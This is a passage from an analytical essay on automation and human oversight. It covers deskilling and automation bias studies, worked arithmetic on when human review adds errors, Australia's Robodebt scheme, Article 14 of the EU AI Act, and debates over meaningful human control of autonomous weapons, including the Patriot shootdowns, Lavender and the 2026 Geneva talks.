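If the skill matters only as a fallback for when the machine is unavailable, it may be worth giving up. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients without a machine and 36 per cent with one, a gain of about the size that Budzyń and colleagues cite from 20 randomised trials. Suppose also that doctors who are used to the machine find them in only 22 per cent of patients without it. Patients are still better off on average as long as the machine is running for more than 43 per cent of examinations, which most hospitals could easily manage. The case for giving up the skill is weaker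 if the machine has faults that only a skilled doctor would catch, because those can do harm even when the machine seems to be working.

David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist who heads the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes tools by how they affect what people can do without them. He calls the abacus and the map *complementary*. People who train for long enough on an abacus can eventually calculate on an imagined one, and someone who studies a map comes to remember a version of it. He calls a pocket calculator or a satellite navigation device *competitive*, because it replaces the user's own ability and may leave them worse off without it than they were before they used it.

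This is a helpful question to ask of any new tool, but the answer depends on how people use it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, some people who used the assistant came away with a good grasp of Trio, and others with almost none. A competitive tool is also not necessarily bad. Few people would give up calculators to regain the mental arithmetic of a Victorian clerk. People can use Krakauer's distinction to identify what they stand to lose, but they still have to decide whether they will miss it.

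Defenders of automation reply that people have always dropped old skills as better tools arrived, and used the time to learn new ones. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king predicts that writing will make people forgetful. He was probably right that readers would memorise less, but nearly everyone thinks writing was worth it. There are signs of a similar exchange today. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do. Faster work came up in 45 per cent of the answers, but 36.9 per cent described work the developers couldn't do before, and 12.4 per cent described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents.

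These are the developers' accounts, and no one tested their skills. Students in the Turkish trial also thought they had learned more than they had. Choudhuri warns that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developers. The reply is convincing where the new skill can do what the old one did, or where nobody needs that done any more. Drivers, for example, don't need to know how to handle a horse. But a developer who directs AI agents without being able to read their code has learned a useful new skill and still cannot tell when the agents have made a mistake.

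The reply also assumes that people will have another skill to move on to. When machines took over weaving, weavers' children could learn trades that machines could not do. If machines come to do new work better than people as soon as it appears, that pattern is a poor guide to what will happen. People might still learn for pleasure or achievement, but those are weak reasons to spend ten years learning to run a power grid.

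### Keeping skills in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. She added that if this seemed laughable, the company would have to pay for simulators. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Occasional practice may not be enough for every skill. After the Polish clinics introduced the program, doctors still worked without it in nearly half of examinations, and if the fall in detection was real, that much practice did not prevent it.

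Practice on real patients also means that some adenomas are missed. With the figures used above, a clinic that did 1,000 of every 10,000 examinations without the machine, to maintain its doctors' skill, would miss adenomas in about 80 more patients. If this practice kept the doctors' unaided detection rate at 28 per cent instead of letting it fall to 22, the clinic would make up for those misses only if the machine broke down for more than about 1,300 of the other 9,000 examinations. Few clinics would tolerate such an unreliable machine, so practice on patients makes sense mainly if it also helps doctors catch the machine's mistakes.

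Simulators avoid this drawback, but as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea and count training among the solutions that can make a problem worse.

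For learners, the best-tested remedy is an AI that gives hints but withholds the answer, as in the Turkish trial. It works only if students cannot easily get the answer from another program. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompts people to reflect on their own thinking, and found that they handed less of it to the AI. That is encouraging, though they may not remember more as a result.

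Schools and employers could also test people without AI. Such tests would show who has the skill and give learners a reason to acquire it. But if employers stop caring whether people can work unaided, fewer people will prepare for the tests.

Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own view of a case before they look at the software's output, a habit that would suit many hospitals. Doctors would get practice on every case, patients would still benefit from the software, and each disagreement would be a chance to find out which was wrong. The habit would use up some of the time that hospitals buy such software to save. The studies Sánchez reviewed did not test whether doctors who work this way keep their skills.

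## Human approval that does not amount to control

A doctor who can still read scans well may approve a machine's wrong reading because she has forty more scans to get through, the machine is nearly always right, and nothing about this scan makes her stop. She has formal control, since no diagnosis goes out without her signature, and the hospital can truthfully say that a person approves every diagnosis. But if she would have signed whatever the machine produced, she has no effective control over the result.

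### Following the machine and waiting for it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other evidence. It leads to errors of *commission*, in which people follow a wrong recommendation that other evidence contradicts, and errors of *omission*, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in a simulated flight task. Eighty students had to follow a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the computer could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the computer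 failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, reports that students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent of them. Students with the computer also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the computer helped them with the other 88 events. A pilot might reasonably choose to use the computer, but she would then be poor at catching its mistakes.

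The students relied on the computer even though they did not think it was infallible. On average they guessed that it had announced about 81 per cent of events, when it had announced 94 per cent. Those who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and the map to the computer made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other indicators to check. Afterwards, these pilots wrote that the warning alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

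### Experiments with newer AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. Designers could at least make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a large language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

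The clearest figures come from a slightly older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly. The AI product did not exist, and one that was wrong so often would presumably never reach patients, so the study cannot be used to estimate how many mistakes radiologists make in practice.

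*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, but wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they had been without any advice.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and had little reason to be careful. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise does not always prevent it.

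*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. From the doctors' notes, the researchers could tell which doctors had received help from a chatbot little better than chance. This suggests that the doctors had not simply copied the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake in them.

People can also give a machine too little weight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. If the tool was better than the judges, their independence made their decisions worse.

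### When review adds errors

Suppose a council's software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every file and catches 20 of the errors, but she also overturns 3 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, or about 28. That leaves about 58 wrong decisions, 30 of them the software's and 28 hers. There would have been only 50 if nobody had reviewed the claims, or if the reviewer had approved them all without reading them.

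Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If she keeps overturning 3 per cent of the correct decisions, she has to catch at least 29 of the 50 errors. If she still catches only 20, she has to overturn no more than about 2 per cent of the correct decisions. The table shows the effect of several changes, each made separately.

| Arrangement | Errors left, on average |
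|---|---|
| No review | 50 |
| Review as described | 58.5 |
| She catches 35 errors instead of 20 | 43.5 |
| She overturns 1% of correct decisions instead of 3% | 39.5 |
| She reads only the 200 most doubtful files, which contain 40 of the errors | 38.8 |
| A colleague checks every reversal, and approves 18 of the 20 good ones and 8 of the bad ones | 40 |

Reading only the doubtful files works well because errors make up a fifth of those files, compared with a twentieth of all files. The reviewer also has five times as long for each one. But this requires a way to identify the doubtful files, and the software may assign its highest confidence scores to some of its worst mistakes.

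Better software makes review harder to justify. If the software made only 10 errors in 1,000, the same reviewer would catch 4 of them and add about 30 new ones. At these rates, she corrects more errors than she adds only if the software makes at least 70 in 1,000. She might intervene less often as the software improved, but she would then have less practice at spotting its mistakes.

Errors are seldom equally bad, but counting them treats them as if they were. A family whose claim is wrongly refused may lose its home, while wrongly granting a claim may cost the council a few hundred pounds. The council could let the reviewer reverse refusals but not approvals. The total number of errors might still rise, but fewer families would lose their homes.

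The reviewer will probably catch more errors if she has information that the software lacks. For example, she may learn that the form was wrong if she can phone the claimant. Otherwise, she has only the same form and is repeating the software's work more slowly.

### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded repayment of welfare benefits from people who often owed nothing. The Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, published its findings in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

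By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. Staff at the Department of Human Services used to review the 20,000 or so files a year in which the two sets of figures differed most. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details before deciding whether there was a debt.

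Under Robodebt, a computer compared the income people had reported with tax office records, and the department told people to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, or agreed with the tax office's total, the system generally divided that total evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt. It often added a 10 per cent penalty.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. If her employer had reported that she worked the whole year, the system would calculate that she had earned A$500 every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden that income while on benefits, and the department could demand back money she was entitled to.

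The department's savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters and told officers to send people to the website. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its staff used to review in a year. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistle-blower's claim that officers could not check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. If that claim is true, even the staff who remained had little effective control.

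People could object, but it was difficult. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. The debt notices did not explain how the debt had been calculated. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

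Some people who appealed to a tribunal won, because its members held that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department recalculated the debts of those who won but kept averaging everyone else's income. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish them. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after two people took their cases to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General advised that averages were not enough.

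The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Commission also knew that some people from whom the department had claimed debts had died by suicide.

### Who was responsible

The averaging rule at the centre of Robodebt was simple enough for a clerk to apply on paper, and the officials who chose it had good reason to know it was wrong. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from those staff had worked out by hand. Government lawyers warned in the same year that averaging might not comply with the law. Officials then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went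 to Cabinet.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. Saying that "the computer" took people's money leaves out these choices. The Commission cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to prosecute the two officials.

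In RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, the researcher Nataliya Ilyushina similarly argues that the failure lay in people's judgement of what the machine could do. But IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's view that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. Staff had occasionally used income averaging before, often with the person's agreement. The computer applied it to vast numbers of people without anyone looking at a payslip or hearing an explanation.

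Robodebt does not support the drift argument, in which people let machines decide because the results are better. The department's own figures showed that the results were worse, and the government could have stopped the scheme at any time. The case is closer to Melman's remark that men may be captives only of other men. The people who received the letters had the right to object, but many lacked the knowledge, time or records to do so.

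Having a person approve each debt would not necessarily have helped. If her job was to check that the system had divided the annual figure correctly, she would have found that it had. To catch a wrong debt, she would have needed the alleged debtor's payslips and the authority to reject the average.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to make human oversight more than formal approval. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's page on Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

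Under amendments made in 2026, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and decisions about public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Robodebt might well have fallen outside them even in Europe, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

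It is unclear how much awareness of automation bias helps. In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Neither did telling students that they must check the computer's instructions, or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the computer had not announced. This gives the awareness requirement some support, at least where a machine gives bad advice.

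Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses too much on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For instance, a provider's excellent warning is useless if an employer expects a decision every thirty seconds.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to human oversight requirements. A regulator could slip cases with known answers into an overseer's ordinary work, then count how many errors she caught and how many correct decisions she overturned. The council needed these two figures to know whether its reviewer was doing any good. The planted cases would have to resemble real ones closely, and someone would have to ensure that wrong decisions on them harmed no one.

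### Ben Green's criticism and the case for review

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these rules require. The rules then make flawed systems look legitimate, because a government can answer any complaint by saying that a person makes the final decision. They also shift blame from those who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

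The council's reviewer illustrates Green's point, because the council could have cited her as a safeguard even though she increased the number of errors. But the institutional checks that Green prefers can also make a bad system look legitimate. After officials misled the Ombudsman, his 2017 report found Robodebt's rules consistent with the law, and ministers cited it against their critics for years. The reliability of evidence given before a system starts depends on the agency's honesty and the investigators' power to demand documents.

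Defenders of human review can reply that, besides reducing errors, it gives people somewhere to appeal, someone who can explain the decision and someone who must answer for it. Carney, an Australian law professor and former tribunal member, ruled against averaging and published an article criticising it in 2018, more than a year before the government gave it up. Without appeals, the people who won their cases at the tribunal would have had no remedy, and Robodebt would probably have lasted longer.

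Appeals also have an advantage over routine approval, because people who appeal often have reason to think the decision was wrong and can supply new evidence. Suppose that 30 of the 50 people with wrong decisions from the council's software appeal, along with 20 people whose decisions were right. If the tribunal corrects 24 of the wrong decisions and wrongly overturns 2 of the right ones, 28 errors remain after it has heard only 50 cases. But the 20 people with wrong decisions who did not appeal may be those least able to deal with forms and officials, and their decisions go uncorrected.

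This reply does not really refute Green, who objects to using a human reviewer as a reason to allow a bad system. Someone can agree with him and still want a right of appeal. It is also unfair to hold an official responsible for a decision if she had two minutes to make it and no power to depart from the rule. The people who chose the rule and set her workload should answer for it instead.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, and publication of important tribunal rulings, which would make it harder for a department to lose one case and carry on as before. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms protect individuals better and may help with harms that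 affect many people at once, though nobody has tested this yet. He also thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes. At the department, those causes surely included pressure to find savings.

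## Meaningful human control of weapons

Governments have argued for more than ten years about weapons that choose their own targets, partly because an army cannot undo the killing of the wrong person the way Australia could refund people Robodebt had wrongly charged. Once activated, an *autonomous weapon* can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know precisely what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Some of these weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot on the ground still chooses each target.

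### Why a person in the loop was not enough

Military writers say that a person is *in the loop* if a weapon cannot fire until she approves, and *on the loop* if it fires by itself unless she stops it. In 2013 the British government assured Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, asked what that would involve and argued that states should keep *meaningful human control* over each attack.

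In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes described someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation. He is in the loop, but he has no more control than a doctor who would sign any diagnosis the software produced. They thought that real control also required predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to intervene, and someone accountable for the result. The word "meaningful" does not set a threshold for any of these conditions.

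### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control what they do if their actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver controls her car in this sense if she would brake for a child in the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to people and machines working together, and set two conditions for control.

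*Tracking* means that the whole system, including its operators, responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, especially moral ones. If a building has become a hospital, soldiers have a good reason not to attack it, and the attack should not happen. *Tracing* means that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to press a button at the moment of attack.

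A landmine fails the tracking condition badly. It responds to weight, so it will kill a soldier, a child or a farmer returning to his field ten years after the war. It may meet the tracing condition at first, since the soldier who buried it understood what it would do, but having someone to blame does not put the mine under control.

A homing missile does better. When a pilot fires one at an enemy aircraft, it steers towards the aircraft's heat, and her reasons for attacking will probably still hold for the few seconds of flight. But if an airliner crosses its path, the missile may follow the airliner's hotter engine instead. The pilot meets the tracing condition only if she knows about this weakness.

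Some guns defend ships against missiles. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second, the ship's radar detects it 6 kilometres away, and the gun has to open fire when the missile is 1.5 kilometres away. The crew have 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. If four missiles arrive together, the crew have less than 4 seconds for each, and if a single missile flies three times as fast, they have 5 seconds. Nobody could check each target properly in that time.

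Even so, the gun can meet both conditions. On an empty sea in wartime, nearly anything that flies at the ship that fast is a missile, so the gun fires when the crew would want it to. A captain who knows what will trigger it can switch it on when an attack is likely and off when friendly aircraft are near. In a strait full of airliners, the same gun with the same captain might not meet them. During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, a Japanese destroyer's gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected safely.

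Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons asked whether people can exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. The example of the ship's gun suggests that they can, as long as the situation they assessed does not change before the weapon fires. A captain can be fairly sure about the next ten minutes at sea, but an officer who sends a drone to search a town for ten hours can be much less sure who will be in the street by the evening.

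Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account leaves hard questions open. A weapon that carried out an order to massacre a village would respond to the commander's reasons. They can exclude this case because they require the weapon to respond to relevant moral reasons, but people who disagree about those reasons will also disagree about whether it is under control. The tracing condition may also be too easy to meet. If the only person who understands a weapon is an engineer a thousand miles away, she can answer for it but has no effective control over the attack.

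### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's software had misclassified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The software's definition of such missiles was very broad because it covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery had poor communications with other units.

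The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the board, the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The operators' screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready, although nobody had ordered it to.

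A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had almost certainly destroyed at least eight. It also criticised the batteries' largely automatic operation and called for operators to be more involved. The design suited a war with many enemy missiles, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over Iraq.

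Whether a battery's crew should trust its software's warnings depends heavily on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft. Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile but mistakes 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft for a missile. If 10 missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft come past, the crew will get 10 correct warnings and about 10 false ones. If 1,000 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft come past, a false warning will be rare. The crew would be right to trust the software only in the second case, although it is equally accurate in both.

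The Tornado case shows why having a person in the loop is not enough. The crew had to approve the launch. Automation bias may have influenced them, but they also had good reason to fear that a missile was about to kill them. The strongest reason not to fire was that the aircraft was British, and the system could not respond to that reason without the identification signal. As for tracing, the software's designers presumably knew how broadly it defined a missile, but the crew who had to decide whether to fire had little training in recognising false alarms.

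### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* into a system called Lavender. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender used data about people in Gaza to estimate how likely each was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

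The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system in question was a database that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

If officers had spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people, they would have needed about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days for one officer. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list would have included about 3,700 people by mistake. These totals are hypothetical, because the investigation does not report that the army reviewed or attacked everyone on the list.

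No independent investigator has been able to check the officers' claims against the army's records. Several officers gave similar accounts, which makes the accounts more credible, but a reader cannot tell how typical their units were. The army's denial is partly about what its rules required, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both could be true, as at the Australian welfare department.

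If the officers are right, lack of time does not excuse the short reviews. A ship's crew may have only 15 seconds to stop a missile, but officers reviewing a list of names can usually take longer. Twenty officers could have spent ten minutes on every name in about 39 working days. This would have made approvals much slower, and the officers told Abraham that their superiors kept pressing them for more targets. The pace was therefore a choice, and commanders could have changed it without improving the software.

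Many proposed rules on autonomous weapons would also not cover Lavender. As the officers described it, the software suggested a person to target, an officer approved and a crew dropped the bomb, so people stayed in the loop.

### Appropriate judgment or firm limits

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". American officials have explained that human judgment need not mean manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend a ship or base against sudden attack.

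The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In 2021, it proposed restrictions on the kinds of target, on the area and duration of an attack, and on use where civilians are present.

The Red Cross would ban a drone that searches a town for an hour and attacks anyone carrying a rifle, because it targets people. The American directive might allow a commander to use it if it had passed its reviews and she had good reason to think only enemy fighters were in the town. An American official could argue that a ban might lead her to shell the town instead and kill more people. But the directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment leaves the decision largely to the military that wants the weapon,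 and outsiders would find it hard to show that the commander had used too little judgment.

Suppliers can set limits too. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, refused to let the US defence department use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

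The department had a fair point that elected governments, not contractors, should decide how a country fights. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails, and it would be odd to expect an engineer to keep quiet about a faulty bridge because the minister approved it. A supplier's refusal has limited effect if the government can buy a similar model from a competitor.

### The talks in Geneva

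Since the mid-2010s, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement. In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. The elements include a description of autonomous weapons and a requirement for control and human judgment.

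Whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript, the chair read the description as covering a weapon that attacks any member of a category it has been given, as distinct from one sent against a particular formation that soldiers have identified. It would presumably cover a missile that flew over a region and attacked any radar it found, but not a homing missile fired at one chosen aircraft.

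States reached this agreement partly by removing parts of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to ethics and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. An ICRC working paper from the month before (2026) had singled out the paragraph on predictability as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the American government wanted flexibility on human judgment.

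The states also disagreed about what they had agreed to. Turkey said that the words "control" and "human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records several other positions:

- Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.
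- China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In an earlier paper it had proposed banning only weapons with a set of extreme features, one of which was that nobody could stop them after launch. A weapon with an off switch would escape such a ban.
- India did not want rules to hold back legitimate research or to stigmatise new technology.
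- France could accept negotiations, and favoured banning some of these weapons and regulating others.
- Austria said that people must always remain in control, and wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to begin.

The review conference ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument over two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules.

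Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had voted a month earlier in favor of negotiating an instrument. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The 163 states could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines in 1997. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.

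### The case for letting weapons decide

Besides defending ships, autonomous weapons can finish an attack when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Jamming makes a drone useless if it has to wait for approval. An army that gives up autonomous drones may have to send soldiers instead, and some of them will die. Critics reply that leaders may start wars more readily if few of their own soldiers are at risk. That may be true, but the same applies to body armour, which few people would deny soldiers to make their leaders more cautious.

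People also make terrible mistakes with weapons. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but frightened crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine can be built without fear for its own life or a desire for revenge, so it could wait longer before firing and might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

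This is the best argument for autonomous weapons, because civilians care more about surviving than about who chose the target. But it depends on machines that can tell a fighter from a farmer with a shovel, or from a fighter trying to surrender, and the Patriot's software could not always tell an aircraft from a missile. A fault in shared software can also make every copy of a weapon fail in the same way at once, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. The *Vincennes* crew might have done better with a computer that warned them they had misread the altitude, and such a computer would not need permission to fire.

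### Dignity and responsibility

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes. WZDM quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called machines that take lives without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued in 2013 that something that cannot understand what a life is worth should not decide to kill a person.

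One difficulty for the dignity argument is that ordinary weapons already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a map reference does not think about the particular people there, and it is hard to see how their deaths are more dignified than death by an autonomous drone. A defender of the argument can reply that the gunner's commander at least had to decide that the attack was worth the lives it might take. This seems right, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area for a short time can make the same decision. The argument is strongest against weapons that search for people over a wide area, where nobody has weighed the deaths of those they find, but it also applies to an officer who approves a bombing after considering it for 20 seconds.

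The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that attacks a column of surrendering soldiers. The programmers warned that it might make mistakes, the commander could not have predicted this one, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that no one could fairly be held responsible for the attack, and that armies should not use autonomous weapons if nobody can be held responsible for what the weapons do.

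Many states reply that the law places duties on people, not machines, so a commander who releases a weapon she cannot predict is responsible for the harm it causes. This argument covers reckless commanders, but it is less convincing when a weapon has worked well for years and then fails in a way no one could have foreseen. A court would probably not convict anyone of a war crime in that case, because a conviction usually requires intent or knowledge. The state could still pay compensation and withdraw the weapon, as it should after an unforeseeable accident with any other weapon.

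### Competition for speed

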